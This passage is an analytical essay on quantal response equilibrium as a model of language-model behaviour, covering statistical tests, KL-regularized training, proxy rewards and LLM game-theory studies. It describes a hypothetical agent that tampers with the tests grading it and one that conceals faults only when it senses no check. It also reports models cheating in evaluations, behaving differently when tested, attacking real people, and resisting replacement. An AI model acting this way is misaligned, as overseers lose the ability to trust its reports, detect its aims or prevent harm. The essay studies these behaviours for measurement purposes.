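A second version of the game, with Row's prize at 0.25 instead of 9, makes the prediction sharper. Regular QRE now requires Row to play heads at most half the time and Column to play heads between 50% and 80% of the time. The rectangles of allowed play in the two games touch only where both players play heads half the time. Goeree and colleagues make this point with a similar pair of games and note that the prediction doesn't require errors to have the same distribution in both.

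All of these restrictions come from monotonicity. Responsiveness concerns changes in payoffs, so it rules out nothing when we observe a single game. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) make this observation in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*. They consider regular QRE too permissive in many games, and add the requirements that all players use the same response function, that only payoff differences matter, and that an action's label doesn't. In games with two actions per player, the player with more at stake must then choose the better action more often. Suppose Row plays heads 90% of the time and Column plays tails 85% of the time in the game with a prize of 9. Regular QRE allows this. But the better action is worth only 0.5 more to Row and 0.8 more to Column, so the stricter version rules it out, because Row chooses the better action more often despite having less at stake. In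 their examples, the added requirements cut the set of allowed outcomes by more than half. On two existing sets of matching pennies experiments, the stricter version did nearly as well as regular QRE.

*Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and requires only that choice probabilities have the same order as expected payoffs, which avoids having to choose a response function. Adding monotonicity to a model with shocks may be more restrictive than requiring monotonicity alone. *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (2019) compares the two approaches and warns that the version with shocks may be misspecified for studying monotone behaviour.

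### Tests that hold the shocks fixed

The theorem lets an analyst choose new shocks for every game, but invariance rules this out. Some restrictions that seem to belong to structural QRE itself also depend on invariance, such as the rule that adding 10 to every payoff does not change the predictions. Haile and colleagues object that Goeree and colleagues assumed invariance without saying so.

Haile and colleagues derived a test from invariance alone. It applies to two games that differ only in their payoffs, and it allows the shocks to a player's different actions to be unequal or correlated in any way. The test ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs change from the first game to the second, starting with the largest gain. In QRE, the probability of the top action can't fall between the games, nor can the combined probability of the top two, the top three and so on. If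 the only actions are heads and tails, for example, heads can't become less likely when its expected payoff rises relative to that of tails.

They also suggest a milder assumption, that Row's shocks stay the same when only Column's payoffs change. Column's behaviour will change, and so will the expected payoffs of Row's actions, but the payoffs in Row's own matrix will not. This assumption would still hold even if larger prizes led to larger errors, so it is a safer starting point for an agent whose training may have made its errors depend on the stakes.

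Two further theorems concern games from which the analyst removes actions. They assume that removing an action leaves the joint distribution of the remaining shocks unchanged, which is weaker than invariance because the distribution may still change when payoffs do. Removing one player's action would normally change how the others play, and so change the expected payoffs of the actions that remain. The theorems avoid this by covering only games in which every other player's payoff depends only on their own action, and two-player games in which the player who loses actions moves first and the other player sees that move. In these games, behaviour is consistent with QRE if and only if it satisfies a list of inequalities. The simplest is that removing an action never makes a remaining one less likely. Another limits how much a player's choices can shift as options are added. For example, if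 Row picks A over B 90% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time, then Row must pick A at least 80% of the time when all three are available.

By 2007 the evidence for fixed error distributions was mixed. Haile and colleagues cite one experiment in which a single distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. They also cite a formal test on auction data that rejected a fixed distribution, and a comparison of several games in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly. Most studies estimated a new λ for each version of a game, so they did not test whether the distribution stayed the same when payoffs changed.

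*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) develops a test of QRE that doesn't require a particular distribution of shocks. For two games, the test multiplies each action's change in expected payoff by its change in probability, then adds up the results. In QRE with invariant shocks, this sum can't be negative, because probability should on the whole move towards actions whose payoffs have improved. Similar inequalities apply to longer cycles of games. In the experiment, 96 students in California each played 40 rounds drawn from four games with three actions per player. The test clearly rejected QRE for the pooled data, and the rejection came entirely from Row players, whose payoffs were the only ones that varied between games. When students were tested individually, the test did not reject QRE at the 5% level for 67 of the 96.

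The gap between these results suggests that people differ in their errors, since pooling their choices assumes that everyone draws shocks from the same distribution. But forty choices spread over several games leave a lot of room for chance, so a pass for one student is weak evidence that QRE describes that student. A failure does not necessarily count against QRE either, because the test also assumes that invariance holds, that players care only about average winnings, and that they always play the same equilibrium if there are several. When Melo and colleagues repeated the test assuming various degrees of risk aversion, though, the results hardly changed.

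Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected much more data per person and assumed less. They had 100 people in Vienna each play 200 matching pennies games in which one prize for each player varied. If Column's prize changes while Row's own payoffs stay fixed, Column's behaviour changes, which changes the expected payoffs of Row's actions in a known way. Row's choices then reveal the distribution of Row's shocks. Repeating this with a different prize for Row should give the same distribution. If it doesn't, the data reject QRE with invariant shocks.

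When the model assumed logit errors and players who cared only about average winnings, the test rejected quantal response for 70% of participants. The figure fell to 30% once Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated both the shape of the error distribution and how much people valued money from the data. Some of these rejections were probably false alarms, because in simulations with 200 choices the test wrongly rejected about one in ten players who did respond quantally. For the pooled data, the test rejected QRE under every specification, which is evidence against QRE as an exact law. QRE was still a good approximation, since the model with a flexible error distribution achieved more than 90% of the improvement over random guessing that any model could have achieved.

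The logit distribution fit the data poorly, because participants made more small errors and more very large ones than it allows, and fewer of moderate size. They also favoured whichever action appeared at the top of the screen, as if it were worth about 3 euros more than it was. This preference breaks the assumption of identical shocks, and an analyst who ignores it will misread the data. When Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated players who followed QRE exactly but with lopsided errors, a test that assumed logit errors rejected QRE in all 1,000 of their larger samples.

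### Listing the same action twice

A less obvious problem with independent shocks across actions is that the prediction depends on how the analyst lists the actions, as with the plans in the centipede game. Suppose a player has two equally good actions. Logit gives each a probability of 1/2. If the analyst lists one of them twice under different names, each of the three entries gets 1/3, so the probability of the duplicated action rises to 2/3 even though the player's options are the same. This happens because each entry draws its own shock, which gives the duplicated action two chances of a high shock.

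Listing a worse action enough times can make it more likely to be chosen than a better one. At λ = 1, a player chooses an action that is better by 1 about 73% of the time. This falls to 58% if the worse action is listed twice and to 48% if it is listed three times. In a game, the repetition also affects the other player. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9 and λ = 1, listing Row's tails twice lowers Row's probability of heads from 0.89 to 0.84 and raises Column's from 0.31 to 0.34, although the Nash equilibrium does not change.

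The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book. It comes from a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the logit formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on their own payoffs, so adding an action lowers the probabilities of all existing actions by the same proportion, even if the new action duplicates one of them.

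The standard remedy in econometrics is to let similar options have correlated shocks. If both copies of an action always receive the same shock, their combined probability stays at 1/2. If the player then tosses a coin to choose between the copies, the three equally good actions have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The axioms of regular QRE don't allow this, because continuity and monotonicity together imply that equally good actions are equally likely. Switching from logit to another regular response function therefore doesn't help. Without this restriction an analyst could explain any behaviour, but with it the model counts a duplicate as a separate action, so the analyst has to remove duplicates before applying the model.

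It is hard to decide which actions count as separate for an agent that reads them as text. "Accept the offer" and "take the deal" may describe the same move, but a language model might treat them as one option or give each phrase its own share of the probability. The analyst can test this by offering the model "accept" and "refuse", then adding a reworded "accept" and comparing the total rate of acceptance. If the rate stays about the same, the two phrases should count as one action. If it rises as much as logit predicts for two separate actions, the model is treating them as separate. Many results would probably fall somewhere in between, and then it would be wrong to list the phrases either as one action or as two.

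The difficulty grows when the agent writes its own reply, because thousands of different sentences can name the same price. If each sentence counted as an action, the predicted price would depend on how many ways there are to phrase it, so the analyst has to group replies by their consequences. Even then, the prediction depends on how many nearly identical actions the analyst lists. If the list includes every whole-dollar price above $100 but only multiples of ten below it, logit gives the upper range about ten times as much probability per dollar when all payoffs are equal.

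A model can also favor certain words or positions, much like the top of the screen in Vienna. If it leans towards the first option in a list, its shocks aren't identically distributed across actions. Randomizing the order on each run corrects this on average, because each action then appears equally often in each position and the shocks become exchangeable. If the model leans towards a word such as "cooperate", the analyst has to use neutral labels and shuffle those as well. The averaged choices will then satisfy monotonicity, but they generally won't follow the logit formula, because an average of different logit curves isn't a logit curve. They also describe only an agent that sees its options shuffled. An agent that always sees "accept" at the top of the list will keep its lean, and its opponents can learn to exploit it.

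## How training ties an agent's errors to its incentives

A language model may be biased towards a word such as "accept" before reward training begins. The bias is then part of the reference policy, the model that reward training starts from, and training may remove only some of it. Such an agent can respond to payoffs much as the logit formula describes and still choose the worse of two actions most of the time.

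### What remains of the reference policy

When developers penalise a model for departing from the reference policy, the usual penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(j) for the probability of action j after training, p₀(j) for its probability under the reference policy and r(j) for its reward. The divergence is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the actions the trained agent takes, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. Training then tries to maximise

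sum of p(j) r(j) − β × sum of p(j) ln(p(j)/p₀(j)).

The solution follows the same steps as the derivation of logit from entropy, except that r(j) − β(ln(p(j)/p₀(j)) + 1) is now what must be the same for every action. Solving for p(j) gives

p(j) = p₀(j) exp(r(j)/β) / [sum of p₀(k) exp(r(k)/β) over all actions k].

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves that this maximum is unique. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, p₀ cancels and the formula is the logit response with λ = 1/β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory work by Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen in the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief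 and the reward as evidence, so a strong prior takes a lot of evidence to overturn.

Suppose the better action has a reward of 1 and the worse one 0, β is 0.5, and the reference policy chooses the better action only 5% of the time. Since exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, the weights are 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37 for the better action and 0.95 for the worse. The trained agent therefore chooses the better action 0.37/1.32 = 28% of the time. More training wouldn't raise this share, because the policy already maximizes the objective. It scores 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the reference policy and −0.50 for always choosing the better action, where the penalty for moving so far from the reference policy exceeds the reward.

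This agent satisfies three of the four axioms of regular QRE. Every action has a positive probability, the probabilities change smoothly, and a higher reward makes an action more likely. If the gap between the rewards grows from 1 to 2, the better action's share rises from 28% to 74%, and at a gap of 3 it reaches 95%. The agent violates only monotonicity. It behaves like a logit player who receives an extra β ln p₀(j) for each action, which in the example makes the worse action worth 1.47 more than the matrix shows. The distribution of the shocks stays fixed when payoffs change, but it isn't the same for both actions. The agent would pass the tests by Haile and colleagues and by Melo and colleagues that compare behaviour across games, because they check only whether probabilities move in the right direction.

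Lowering the sampling temperature can make the better action less likely. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the better action's share from 28% to 13%. Halving β instead raises the share from 28% to 74%. Both changes make the agent less random, but only halving β gives the reward more weight relative to the reference policy.

In a game, the violation may not show in the equilibrium probabilities. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, suppose β is 1 for both players, Row's reference policy plays heads 5% of the time, and Column's is uniform. In equilibrium Row plays heads 62% of the time and Column 44%, compared with 89% and 31% when both reference policies are uniform. Row still plays the better action more often, because the prize is large enough to outweigh its reference policy's bias toward tails, and the probabilities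 lie inside the rectangle that regular QRE allows. Row also earns slightly more than with uniform reference policies, 2.67 instead of 2.59, because Column has less reason to avoid heads. With a prize of 1, the violation is visible, because Column plays heads 70% of the time, which makes heads Row's better action, but Row plays it only 7% of the time.

The reference policy removes one difficulty with logit, its dependence on how the analyst lists the actions. If the reward depends only on the price an agent asks, and not on the wording, we can add up the probabilities of all the sentences that name the same price. The formula then holds for prices as well as for sentences, with p₀ as the total reference probability of each price. Similarly, splitting "accept" into two phrases doesn't change the probability of accepting, as long as the reference policy divides the same total between them.

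Fan points out that practical training algorithms only approximate the objective, so real policies may differ noticeably from those the formula predicts. An action with a reference probability of one in a billion may never come up during training, in which case no reward can reinforce it. The formula gives such an action a positive probability, but to an analyst the agent will seem not to have that action at all.

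### When the score differs from the payoff

The calculation so far assumed that training rewards the payoff the analyst uses. Suppose instead that two actions have true payoffs of 1 and 0, but the proxy rewards used in training are 1 and 1.5. An agent that follows the logit formula using the proxy rewards chooses the worse action 62% of the time at precision λ = 1 and 92% at λ = 5. If it responded to the true payoffs, these figures would be 27% and less than 1%. Greater precision therefore makes this agent's mistakes more frequent, whereas QRE predicts that a more precise player makes fewer.

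The agent satisfies every axiom of regular QRE with respect to the score. It breaks monotonicity only with respect to the true payoffs in the analyst's matrix, and it may also break responsiveness if the score doesn't change when those payoffs do. If an analyst fits a logit λ to the true payoffs, the best fit to an agent that errs 92% of the time is λ = 0, because no λ of zero or above can make the worse action more likely than the better one. The analyst would conclude that the agent chooses completely at random, although its λ with respect to the score is 5.

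A proxy usually agrees with the true payoff over most of the ordinary range of behaviour, which makes the problem harder to notice. Imagine that a coding agent can give up, solve the task, or tamper with the tests that grade it. Only solving has any true value, but tampering scores highest, at 1.5, against 1 for solving and 0 for giving up. The reference policy gives up 69% of the time, solves 30% and tampers 1%. The table shows what happens as the penalty for leaving the reference policy weakens:

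| 1/β | Gives up | Solves | Tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 53% | 3% |
| 3 | 9% | 79% | 12% |
| 5 | 1% | 70% | 29% |
| 10 | 0% | 17% | 83% |

As 1/β rises to about 3, the agent's error rate falls from 70% to 21%, as it would for a QRE player who is becoming more precise. Beyond that point the error rate rises to 83%, because the penalty becomes too weak to keep the agent close to the reference policy, which rarely tampers. Extrapolating from the initial decline would therefore wrongly predict that the errors vanish. The penalty prevents errors here, although it causes them in the earlier example.

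Current models do find such shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. These findings show that models sometimes score well without achieving the intended result, but they don't by themselves show that a faulty reward in training caused the behaviour.

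### Mistakes that serve another aim

Structural QRE assumes that an agent's payoff shocks do not depend on whether anyone is watching. If the hidden part of the agent's payoff instead follows a pattern, its choices can look noisy even though none of them are random.

Suppose an agent can report or conceal a fault in its own work. The analyst values reporting at 1 and concealing at 0, but training has led the agent to act as if concealing is worth 1 if nobody checks and −4 if somebody does, and reporting is worth 0 either way. If the agent thinks a check has probability t, concealing has an expected value of (1 − t) − 4t, or 1 − 5t, so the agent conceals whenever t is below 0.2.

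In 90% of the analyst's test runs, the prompt looks enough like a test to push t above 0.2. The analyst sees a 10% error rate and estimates λ at ln 9, about 2.2. The logit formula then predicts that if reporting mattered five times as much, the agent would conceal only about once in 59,000 cases. But if only 30% of cases in ordinary use look like tests, the agent will conceal in the other 70%, however much reporting matters to the analyst. The prediction fails because it assumes that errors keep the same distribution from one situation to the next. Another player who based their expectations on the test results would also hold wrong beliefs about this agent.

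There is a good deal of evidence that models recognise tests, but less about what they do as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found in one such test that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. That figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or whether that conclusion changed its choices.

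Anthropic's own audit of the model measured something closer to behaviour. Investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal states connected test awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Awareness might have made the model more cautious, less cautious, or different in a way unrelated to safety, and QRE would need a different correction in each case.

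Measuring the effect requires changing the evidence of testing while holding everything else fixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this on a small scale with a task built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included an extra line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 looks much more like a response to incentives than like noise, but it comes from one line in one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, which a model could follow without expecting any consequences.

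Asking a model what it believes doesn't establish why it made an error. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated may therefore be a justification for the attack rather than its cause. An analyst who built a corrected payoff matrix from the model's explanations could easily get it wrong.

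Good behaviour in tests is ambiguous for the same reason. In a separate evaluation of two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI found that neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that awareness of being evaluated had changed their behaviour.

### Systematic and random errors

Giving a model the same task many times can show how much of its error is noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* to test a suggestion by one of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that as AI systems become more intelligent, they may fail by being inconsistent rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They divided error into a systematic part, the squared bias, which measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and a random part, the variance, which measures how much its answers scatter around that average. They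 call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Take a question with four options that a model answers correctly 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are all the same, the random share is 40%. If they are spread evenly over the other three options, it is 60%. (These figures use the squared-error version of the measure, with one definite answer per run. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on KL divergence, and report similar results with both.)

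The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software problems, and questions such as whether a model would accept being shut down. Most tasks had at least 30 runs. For the multiple-choice questions, these runs used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, three times each, so the "random" part of the error includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance in sampling.

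The clearest result is that the random share of models' error grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to come with longer reasoning, however, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the experiments on reasoning length are not enough to settle the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues did hold difficulty fixed in one comparison, by splitting the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. But the models determined how long each run was, so whatever made a run incoherent may also have made it longer.

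The results on model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

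RobertM's more basic objection is that the measure is a ratio. A model that almost never errs can be highly "incoherent" if its few errors are random, and a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. The objection is especially strong for QRE. With two options and one definite answer per run, the random share of the squared error equals the share of correct answers. A logit player facing a payoff difference of 1 would have an incoherence of 73% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 5. The agent with the faulty proxy would have 38% and 8% at the same values of λ. The measure does separate the two, but in this case it adds no information beyond the error rate.

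In a reply, the research team accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that some of the writing had overstated the implications and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", which the later text changes to "error-incoherence". Another critic argues in *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that the measure still combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

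A large random share of error isn't enough to support QRE. A model that chooses at random whatever the stakes has high variance, but it makes errors with large losses no less often than errors with small ones. Variance can also come from a deliberate policy. If an agent conceals faults only when it sees no sign of a test, and those signs differ from run to run, its policy will be measured as variance. The policy will go undetected if every run looks like a test. RobertM similarly objects that the paper basically assumes away models that deceive on purpose.

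Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry about poorly specified objectives, where they expect the second gap to dominate because more capable models would reduce the variance and the first gap towards zero. The proxy calculation gives the same result at high λ, where almost all the remaining error comes from the score.

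### Telling noise from another objective

With two actions, a useful plot shows the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the better action's probability divided by the worse one's) against the difference in payoff. For a logit player, the log-odds are λ times the difference, so the line passes through zero. A reference policy shifts the line up or down by ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)), where p₀ is the reference probability of the better action. In the earlier example, the log-odds are −0.94 when the difference is 1 and 1.06 when it is 2. The slope of 2 gives β = 0.5, and extending the line back to a difference of zero gives −2.94, the logarithm of the reference odds of 1 to 19. If the formula is exactly right, two measurements are enough to recover β and p₀, but testing the formula requires at least three.

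A proxy that adds a fixed bonus of 1.5 to the worse action also produces a straight line that misses zero, so changing the payoffs can't distinguish the bonus from a lean in the reference policy. If the developers still have the model from before its reward training, they can tell the two apart by measuring that version, which will show only the lean. They can also train again with a smaller β. Weakening the penalty makes the reference policy's lean matter less, while an error that comes from the reward grows.

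Repeated sampling is an easier check. If each answers three times and the majority answer counts, a player who errs 27% of the time because of noise will err 18% of the time, but the agent whose reference policy produces a 72% error rate will err 81% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found the corresponding pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias didn't change. Averaging is less informative about an agent that reacts to signs of testing, because all the answers in a group may come from prompts with the same signs.

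To test for a suspected aim, the most useful change to a model's situation is one that would matter only to an agent with that aim. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, for example, the experimenter can compare cases where interfering would work with cases where it plainly wouldn't. A model with a general habit of interfering should keep doing so in both, while a model trying to avoid shutdown should interfere less often when it can't succeed.

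Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) applied this approach in *Propensity Inference*, collecting more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model a chance to do something its users would object to, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. The researchers independently varied twelve features of the setting. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included a conflict between the model's goal and the users', a threat to replace the model, human review of its actions, and whether the forbidden action would work. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, should not matter to such an agent.

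The two groups of features predicted the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, telling it not to take actions that people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. The researchers did not find that strategic features mattered more in more capable models, but they found some evidence that those models were more sensitive to goal conflicts. They acknowledge that classifying features as strategic required judgement. The results suggest that these models' misbehaviour was partly systematic, but mostly not the calculated pursuit of an aim. A QRE model of their behaviour would have to include both the incentives and the wording of the instructions.

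The statistical model in that study has the same form as a two-action logit response, with the combined effect of the features in place of λ times the payoff difference. A feature that doubles the odds of misbehaviour has the same effect as adding 0.69/λ to the payoff from misbehaving. An analyst can therefore use such measurements to correct a payoff matrix, provided the features affect the agent's choices in the way payoffs would.

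Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a selection bias in this sort of experiment. Researchers who see no misbehaviour often adjust a scenario until some appears. Almost any change to a scenario selected for its high rate of misbehaviour will lower that rate, so misbehaviour may decline when researchers remove the threat to the model even if the threat had no effect. The team reduced this problem by tuning their scenarios on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

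### When a corrected payoff is enough

If the agent's errors come from its reference policy, the analyst can add β ln p₀(j) to the payoff of each action and compute an ordinary logit QRE with λ = 1/β. An equilibrium still exists, and the usual software will find it. But when the penalty is very strong, the agents play their reference policies instead of choosing uniformly, and this different starting point can determine which equilibrium they reach as the penalty weakens. In the two-player game of shared effort, high effort has a higher payoff than low effort only if the other player chooses it more than 40% of the time. The path from uniform play leads to "both high", but if both reference policies choose high effort 30% of the time, the path leads to "both low".

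If the training proxy is known, the modeler can simply use it as the payoff. For a bidding agent trained on the number of auctions it wins rather than its profit, the payoff matrix should contain wins. The corrected model may predict very well, but its λ then measures how closely the agent pursues wins, so a high λ doesn't show that it bids profitably.

Both corrections need evidence from outside the game being explained. If the analyst can freely choose a correction for every action, logit can match any set of positive probabilities in a single game, which is the problem Haile and colleagues identified with freely chosen shocks. The evidence can come from the reference policy's own probabilities, the reward used in training, or behaviour in other games. The correction must also carry over to new payoffs. It may not if the agent trained at one level of stakes and now plays at another, because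 its policy no longer adjusts to the reward and its response to the new stakes depends on what it learned to do with information about stakes.

An analyst modelling an agent that behaves differently under test needs two sets of payoffs, one for situations that look like tests and one for those that don't. QRE can accommodate this if the analyst treats them as two games. The second set is harder to estimate, because any experiment that measures it must not look like a test to the agent. Records of ordinary use can help, but the analyst often doesn't know the true payoffs in them. If the agent becomes better at recognising tests, some situations will move from one game to the other, and an estimate from last year's model may not apply to this year's.

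## Do language models err less when errors cost more?

Suppose a language model faces the same choice between two actions 100 times and picks the better one 73 times. For each value of λ, the logit formula gives a probability p of picking the better action. The probability of this exact series of answers is then p^73 × (1 − p)^27, which is largest at p = 0.73. If the better action's payoff is 1 higher than the other's, the maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is therefore ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99.

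That estimate doesn't yet show that the model errs less when errors cost more, because any rate of picking the better action, from 50% upwards, has a λ that fits it. Testing this requires changing the payoffs while keeping λ fixed. At λ = 0.99, the model should pick the better action 88% of the time when it pays 2 more than the other.

### Solving for the opponent or observing it

In a game, the payoff difference depends on what the opponent does. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) compares two ways of calculating it. The first solves for the whole equilibrium at each λ, as McKelvey and Palfrey did. The second, the simpler method Turocy tried on Ochs's data, uses the opponents' observed choice frequencies and so treats each player as facing an ordinary decision. If the players are in a logit QRE, both methods converge on the same λ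 as the data accumulate.

If they aren't, the two methods can give estimates as far apart as infinity and zero, as they do for the last four rounds of Ochs's game with a prize of 4. Bland and Turocy explain why. When the players share one λ, the second method picks the λ at which their predicted total winnings equal what they earned against the observed frequencies. In those rounds Row and Column together averaged 1.39 per round, in the game's original units. They would have earned 1.43 by tossing coins against the same opponents, and no λ above zero fits players who earn less than that.

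In many experiments with language models, the other player exists only in the prompt, and the model makes a single choice. The analyst then has to assume what the model expects that player to do, and a wrong assumption distorts the estimate of λ.

### Why sampling temperature is not 1/λ

A model that answers in one word draws word j with probability proportional to exp(s(j)/T), where s(j) is its score for the word and T is the temperature. This matches the logit response for all payoffs only if the score is linear in the expected payoff, s(j) = a + b × u(j), with the same a and b for every action. In that case λ = b/T, so halving the temperature doubles λ, but λ equals 1/T only if b is 1 in the payoff units used.

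Training does not guarantee that a model's score for an action rises linearly with the payoff. If the score were the logarithm of the payoff, for example, the model would follow Luce's power rule with exponent 1/T, and multiplying every payoff by ten would not change its choice probabilities.

Reasoning weakens the connection further, because temperature acts on each token of the reasoning, not on the final choice as a whole. Suppose a model starts its reasoning in one of two ways. The first, with probability 0.4, always leads to heads. The second, with probability 0.6, leads to heads 40% of the time and otherwise to tails. At temperature 1, the model answers heads 64% of the time. At temperature zero, it always starts the second way and answers tails. Lowering the temperature has removed the more common answer, which can't happen with a one-word reply.

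Temperature may hardly affect even one-word replies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, such as 1/4. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Google's Gemma 4 picked the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its one-letter answers, at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The gap between the model's scores for the two letters was presumably so large that a sixfold change in temperature made no visible difference. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 became less extreme at higher temperatures, but its choices still didn't match the stated probabilities.

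### One number for depth and precision

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt to fit a relative of QRE to language models, in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*. They tested 22 models, the newest from early 2025, on 13 games, with 30 runs of each game at temperature 1. The games included versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, and the stag hunt, where cooperation gives the highest payoff but only if both players choose it. The basic prompt required the model to give its choice without showing any reasoning.

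Jia and colleagues fitted a model called truncated QRE, which drops the assumption that players' expectations are correct. Each player has a depth of reasoning k. A player of depth 0 chooses at random. A player of depth k assumes all opponents are shallower and makes a logit response to them with precision λ = γk. The depths follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, which they report as the measure of strategic reasoning.

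OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest τ in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and OpenAI's o1 in four, counting ties. No model did well in every game. In the basic competitive game, o1 scored 4.74 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08, but in the basic prisoner's dilemma o1 scored 0.14 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.72. A prompt to reason step by step raised Claude 3 Opus's τ from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51.

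These scores are hard to interpret. A higher τ means that players think further ahead, but because λ = γk, it also means that they make fewer errors, and the data may not separate the two effects. Suppose one action's payoff is 1 higher than the other's whatever the opponent does. The model predicts that players choose the better action 82% of the time if the average depth τ is 1 and γ is extremely large, but also if τ is 3 and γ is 0.6. A symmetric game with two actions yields only one observed frequency, which cannot determine both τ and γ.

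The scores also have a ceiling. In one game with uncertain payoffs, six models have the same score, τ = 4.225, probably because each gave the same answer in all 30 runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, o1's score of 0.14 implies that 87% of its choices were random. But a model that deliberately cooperated about half the time would get the same score, because the payoff matrix doesn't include any reason to cooperate.

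Jia and colleagues varied the stakes by running the competitive game with payoffs roughly doubled and with payoffs cut to about a third or less. τ was higher in the high-stakes version for 11 of the 22 models and higher in the low-stakes version for the other 11. This is weak evidence on whether models err less when errors lose them more payoff, because γ could also differ between versions, and multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change the predictions if γ falls to a tenth. The versions also differed in more than their stakes, because the payoffs didn't all change in the same proportion. For example, one payoff of 8 became 15 in the high-stakes version and 2 in the low-stakes version.

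### When empty answers count as moves

In a more ambitious study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ itself and initially presented it as a measure of strategic sophistication. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), they reexamined 1,855 games that they had run among seven models in February 2026, and withdrew much of what they had first claimed.

The estimates depend most on Strategic Claim, a ten-round bluffing game. In each round, both players privately receive a number from 1 to 6. Each player claims to hold that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold for challenging the other player's claim. They challenge if the claim is at or above the threshold. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If a player challenges an honest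 claim, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

The software limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Two reasoning models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini, often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program silently entered a default move (a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5) for 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. The λ values that the first version reported for these two models in this game therefore described the program's default rather than the models' behavior.

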